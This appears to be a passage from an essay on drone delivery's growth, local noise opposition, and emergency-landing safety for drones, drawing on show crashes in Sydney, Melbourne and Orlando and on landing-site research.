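By October 2026, more than 3 million customers could use the drone delivery service that Wing runs with the retailer Walmart, according to *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Wing announced that the partners plan to reach more than 40 million Americans from over 270 locations by 2027 (*Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*, sUAS News, 2026). *Wing and Walmart are bringing drone deliveries to Denver and Seattle in 2027* (Holt, 2026) reported that Wing's aircraft can now carry up to five pounds (2.3 kilograms), which is more than twice the load of 2022. Walmart is also adding 300 sites with another operator, Zipline, according to *Walmart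 Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation with 300 New Zipline Sites* (Ohlemeier, 2026).

These are no longer small trials, but drones still carry a tiny share of all deliveries. Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars to the skies*, collected the companies' figures in August:

| Company | Drone deliveries | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
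| Amazon | hundreds of thousands in 2026 so far | nearly 20 million packages a day in the US by all means |
| DoorDash | tens of thousands to date | more than 10 billion orders to date across its network |
| Walmart | approaching 2 million to date | announced its first million in May 2026 |
| Zipline | one every 20 seconds worldwide | target with Uber of 1 million a day by the end of 2029 |

Over most of a year, Amazon's drones carried fewer packages than the company delivers in two hours. Zipline's rate works out to 4,320 deliveries a day, and the target it shares with Uber is more than 230 times that. By volume, Roberts's forecast has held so far, but Walmart's rapid growth suggests it may not for long.

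His view of dense areas has also held up reasonably well. DoorDash told Sataua that human couriers still handle most of its orders, including those that require navigating an apartment building. Wing and Walmart have named Philadelphia and the San Francisco Bay Area among their next markets, but a service can cover a metropolitan area from suburban stores without delivering to the towers at its center.

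Drones are hard to ignore for people who live near a busy depot. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas*, reported one complaint that "it's like a beehive up there" in Richardson, a Dallas suburb close to a large Amazon warehouse. Residents there also objected to low flights and to regulators' failure to step in, according to Rowe (2026), in *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*. Their complaints are very similar to Bonython's. Liu (2026), in *Drone delivery could cut pollution. Can communities live with the noise?*, described the same trade-off that Roberts had weighed between cleaner deliveries of small packages and noise under the flight path.

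In October 2026, after many emails from residents, the city council of Portland, Oregon, voted 11 to 0 to request a moratorium on Amazon drone facilities (Quinn, 2026, *City council votes on drone moratorium request as Amazon pulls out*). By early December the council was preparing to vote on an emergency moratorium. Towns in Massachusetts and South Carolina had also moved to restrict or prohibit launch sites or operations (Kaye, 2026, *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US Lives on the Ground*).

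The American evidence complicates Roberts's idea that the public grants or refuses a social licence. Millions of people can use drone delivery and many do, but some who live beside the depots want it stopped. Even if a national majority supported it, local opinion and local planning powers would count for more in Richardson or Portland.

Australians may soon have to consider again whether they would accept drone delivery. Slashdot's *Amazon Evaluating Drone Deliveries In Australia, Asia* (2026) reports that Amazon has advertised for someone to obtain the approvals it would need to deliver by drone in Australia, though the company says it is still evaluating the country.

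## What an autonomous aircraft must do when something fails

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off from Cockle Bay, part of Sydney's Darling Harbour, for a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Many soon flew out of formation, and 89 came down. Nobody was hurt, but the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

In June, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts used the accident as the starting point for an article in The Conversation. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2026) lists it under its original title, which begins *Flying taxis and delivery drones could soon crowd city skies*. The two engineers argued that testing and backup systems will never prevent every failure. An aircraft can't pull over, so it must be able to land safely with a fault, and it should be ready to do so at any point in the flight. Mejias has worked on the problem for longer than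 Roberts. QUT lists a national fellowship project on aircraft emergencies that Mejias began in 2012.

### What brought the Sydney drones down

Mejias and Roberts wrote that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The show's operator, Skymagic, gave that explanation. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, quoted the company as saying the radio environment changed unexpectedly after take-off. The drones could no longer fix their positions accurately enough, so some began failsafe landings. Skymagic's explanation is plausible, because drones flying in close formation need to know their positions to within centimetres.

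No investigator has confirmed it, however. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau opened an inquiry, which it expected to finish in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026). It appears not to have published a final report by early December.

The article also simplified where the drones fell. Mejias and Roberts described almost 90 falling into the water, but *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (Cove, 2026) reports that 83 did, while the other six hit the ground and structures including a bridge. Skymagic said no drone left the show's safety boundary. A witness told the ABC that drones had smashed onto the wharf and that one had come down within metres of people he was with. Both accounts could be true if the boundary included part of the wharf, and the drones' flight data should settle whether they are.

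### How small faults add up

Engineers protect an aircraft against single faults through redundancy, which means giving it more than one of anything it can't fly without. Mejias and Roberts mentioned multiple motors, backup flight computers and software that can tolerate faults. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 flights. If a second computer fails independently at the same rate, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million flights.

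That calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. Two computers running the same faulty software may fail together, and a spare motor doesn't help an aircraft that can no longer determine its position.

Mejias and Roberts added that minor faults can combine into something serious. This happened at a drone show in Melbourne in July 2023, when 427 of 500 drones ended up in Victoria Harbour, according to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. The pilot measured the wind only at ground level, where the last readings were 12 to 14 knots, just under the drones' limit of 15.6 knots (29 km/h). The control software displayed the wind speed affecting the drones in flight, but the pilot didn't know about this display, and the software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit. The wind over the harbour was more than twice the limit. The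 drones, which were meant to fly about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, drifted and collided.

The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position. Less than a minute later the control computer began losing contact with the drones, and within about 20 seconds it had lost contact with almost 400. The pilot could no longer control those drones, which had only their built-in procedures to follow.

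The task of responding to a failure passes from the pilot to the aircraft. Mejias and Roberts described this as a transfer of responsibility, but Australian rules still require a licensed pilot to be in charge of a delivery drone, and a computer can't answer to a regulator or a court.

### Finding a place to land

The article divides an emergency landing into understanding the surroundings, choosing the site with the lowest risk and guiding the aircraft there. It is for general readers and doesn't explain how a computer would do each step. *Forced Landing Technologies for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Mejias, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2009), published 17 years earlier, describes in detail a system designed for a winged drone that has lost its engine and has to glide down.

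The aircraft builds a map of possible landing sites from camera images, its position and height, and an elevation map. The 2009 software looked for edges in the image and treated areas without edges as free of obstacles. It ruled out the brightest areas, which were usually roofs or cars. It then checked whether the remaining space could fit a rectangle large enough for the landing, and classified the surface as grass, water or something else. In trials on a Cessna 172, the method found large open areas every time. Of these, 92 per cent were clear, and the rest contained small obstacles, such as trees, that the camera could not pick out from that height.

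Cities have fewer large open areas and more hazards that a camera can miss. Mejias and colleagues noted that pilots often can't see power lines and instead infer their presence from nearby houses. The elevation map had one reading about every 90 metres, which is too coarse to show a single building. Vibration and noisy sensor data can also make a bad site briefly look safe. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) addresses this by having the computer build up evidence over many video frames before it commits to a site. The method worked in a laboratory and in simulation, but it takes time, which a falling aircraft may not have.

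People are even harder to account for, because a sports field may be empty in the morning and full by the afternoon. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) tests an AI model that uses aerial images and local information, such as the time of day and whether a football match is on nearby. The model recognised risks such as crowds and temporary structures better than earlier methods did, but it is still too large to run on a drone without a connection.

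To choose a site, the computer needs the list of candidates, the wind and an estimate of how far the aircraft can still fly. *Emergency Landing Decision Method for Unmanned Aircraft* adds the urgency of the fault. Mejias and colleagues set a strict order of priorities: avoiding human casualties, then damage to other people's property, then loss of the aircraft and finally loss of its cargo. They counted only sites within 85 per cent of the theoretical gliding range, to allow for wind. They also favoured a cluster of sites over an isolated one, in case an obstacle came into view lower down. Mejias and Roberts wrote in 2026 that the closest site is therefore not always the safest.

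Most of the 2009 system's criteria came from the guidance given to human pilots, but they did not include the advice to land near people, who could help after a crash. A drone with no one aboard should come down as far from people as it can. The advice would matter again for air taxis, which the 2026 article also covers, because their passengers might need an ambulance.

Computers can still choose bad landing sites. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), an AI model that interprets images picked landing sites in 20 test runs. It landed the drone safely 15 times, always on an open rooftop. Twice it chose a highway, and twice a roof crowded with air-conditioning equipment. In the remaining run it mistook pipes for wildlife and kept rejecting a clear roof until it ran out of attempts and had to land anyway. A highway is flat and free of trees, so a system that mainly looks for flat, open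 ground will tend to select it.

Finally, the computer has to turn the chosen site, the wind and the state of the aircraft into control commands. This was the weakest part of the 2009 system. In 500 simulated landings, with random starting positions and winds of up to 60 knots (111 km/h), only 151 ended inside the landing site. The team then wrote a better path planner. In a published example with a 10-knot wind, the aircraft was about a metre off course when it reached the start of its final approach.

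The team left the rest of the descent for later research. They assumed that GPS would work down to 400 or 500 feet (about 120 to 150 metres) and that the aircraft might need other sensors below that. Wing's drones cruised at 40 to 60 metres, so a delivery drone that failed at that height would already be below the altitudes this work covered. The simulations also left out gusts, and Mejias and Roberts listed changing winds around buildings among the particular dangers of cities.

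### Three seconds from 50 metres

A simple calculation shows how little time there might be. As an illustration, take a 5-kilogram drone, about the weight of Wing's, that loses all lift at a height of 50 metres. Ignoring air resistance and forward speed:

- the fall lasts √(2 × 50 ÷ 9.81), or about 3.2 seconds
- the drone hits the ground at 9.81 × 3.2, or about 31 metres a second (113 km/h)
- the energy of the impact is 5 × 9.81 × 50, or about 2.5 kilojoules.

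If the drone was flying at 110 km/h when it failed, it would also travel about 98 metres forward as it fell, and that speed would nearly double the energy of the impact. Air resistance would lengthen the fall and reduce the speed somewhat, but the drone could still fail above an empty park and come down on a busy road.

Three seconds is too short to survey the ground, compare sites and turn towards one, so the aircraft needs to have chosen a site before the fault occurs. In practice, this is what it means for an emergency landing to be "planned for throughout the flight", as Mejias and Roberts put it.

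The example also shows a limit of their proposal, which is that a drone with no lift and no control can't reach any landing site. Planning a landing helps only if enough motors still work or the aircraft can glide. After a total failure, the safety of people on the ground depends on the drone being light, having a parachute, or flying a route the operator chose over empty land. Roberts said in 2022 that delivery companies chose such routes.

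During the 2016 Medical Express contest, the engine of CanberraUAV's support helicopter stopped in flight. According to the UAV Challenge, the helicopter autorotated to the ground, meaning air flowing up through the rotor kept the blades turning and slowed the descent. It still landed hard enough to cause significant damage.

### From the harbour to the street

Mejias and Roberts took some reassurance from the Sydney accident. Safety procedures came into operation, they wrote, so the drones "did not simply disappear from the sky", and nobody was injured.

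That was largely because the drones were flying over a harbour. In "land" mode, the drones in the Melbourne show descended to whatever was directly below, and they had no sensors to detect obstacles. Skymagic used a different model, but most of the drones it lost also came down in the water. Landing this way involves none of the searching and choosing that the article calls for. It works over an empty harbour, but over a street a drone could land in traffic.

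Show drones are also light. Those in Melbourne weighed 725 grams, so one falling from 50 metres would hit with about a seventh of the energy of the 5-kilogram drone in the example. But delivery drones don't fly in tight formation, so a single failure is less likely to bring down dozens of others.

A drone show can injure spectators even when it is planned over water. In December 2024, 500 drones took off for a Christmas show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The city's contract called for them to fly over the lake and clear of the crowd, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control of Orlando Christmas*. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes several errors that combined. The crew had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The show was 7 degrees out of alignment,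 which brought its virtual fence too close to the audience, and the crew had set the fence at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. Drones collided, and one weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him.

A crash in Browns Plains, in Logan, is a better guide to what can happen over a suburb. On 29 September 2022 a Wing drone carrying a food order came down on an 11,000-volt power line, caught fire and fell to the ground. UAS Vision's *Wing Delivery Drone Crashed into Powerlines* reports that a spokesman for Energex, the electricity distributor, said the drone itself had not cut the power. Energex switched the supply off to inspect the damage safely. About 2,300 homes and businesses lost electricity, most for 45 minutes, according to Digital Trends' *Oops! Drone delivery crash knocks out power for thousands*.

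That one drone, carrying one meal, disrupted far more people than the 89 that fell at Vivid Sydney. Roberts knew the hazard well. In a 2006 paper he wrote with Mejias and others, a hovering vehicle had to find a safe landing place in a scaled test environment that included power lines.

### Is the response to failure neglected?

Mejias and Roberts claimed that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures, and that there is "far less discussion about what happens after a failure occurs". They gave no figures or examples to support this.

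Researchers, at least, have discussed emergency landing for more than 20 years. In 2003, the Brisbane group that Mejias belonged to identified it as an obstacle to civilian drones. In *Automating Human Thought Processes for a UAV Forced Landing* (2009), Eng, Mejias and colleagues tried to reproduce how a pilot plans a landing without an engine. *New research to help safer emergency aircraft landings* (2012) quotes Mejias complaining that drones in trouble had no way to find the safest spot. "In most cases they just drop," he said in The Engineer's *Sense and avoid systems set to aid UAVs in commercial use*.

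Trapnell (2015) reported in *Automated system enables unmanned aircraft to land* that by February 2015 his team had tested an automated landing system on a Cessna and a small drone. The team called the system "Detect, Think, Act", which is almost exactly the sequence in the 2026 article. In 2017 the organisers of the contest Roberts co-founded added an emergency-landing target to the rules for the next Medical Express.

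The claim is more convincing for industry, judging by what drone show companies did after their accidents. The Melbourne operator introduced a second approved pilot, test flights to measure the wind, and predetermined points at which the crew could stop a launch. The Orlando operator proposed more preparation time, extra training and a second person to check each step. These measures make a failure less likely, but they don't change where a drone comes down if it fails.

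The claim applies less clearly to regulators. One of CASA's tests for flights near people is whether the drone would seriously harm anyone it hit, which is entirely about what happens after a failure. But an operator can pass that test with a light enough drone, even one that cannot look for a safer place to land. It is too broad to say that regulators ignore the consequences of a crash, but the criticism is fairer when applied to emergency landing. Trapnell reported in 2015 that the necessary standards for it had not yet been written.
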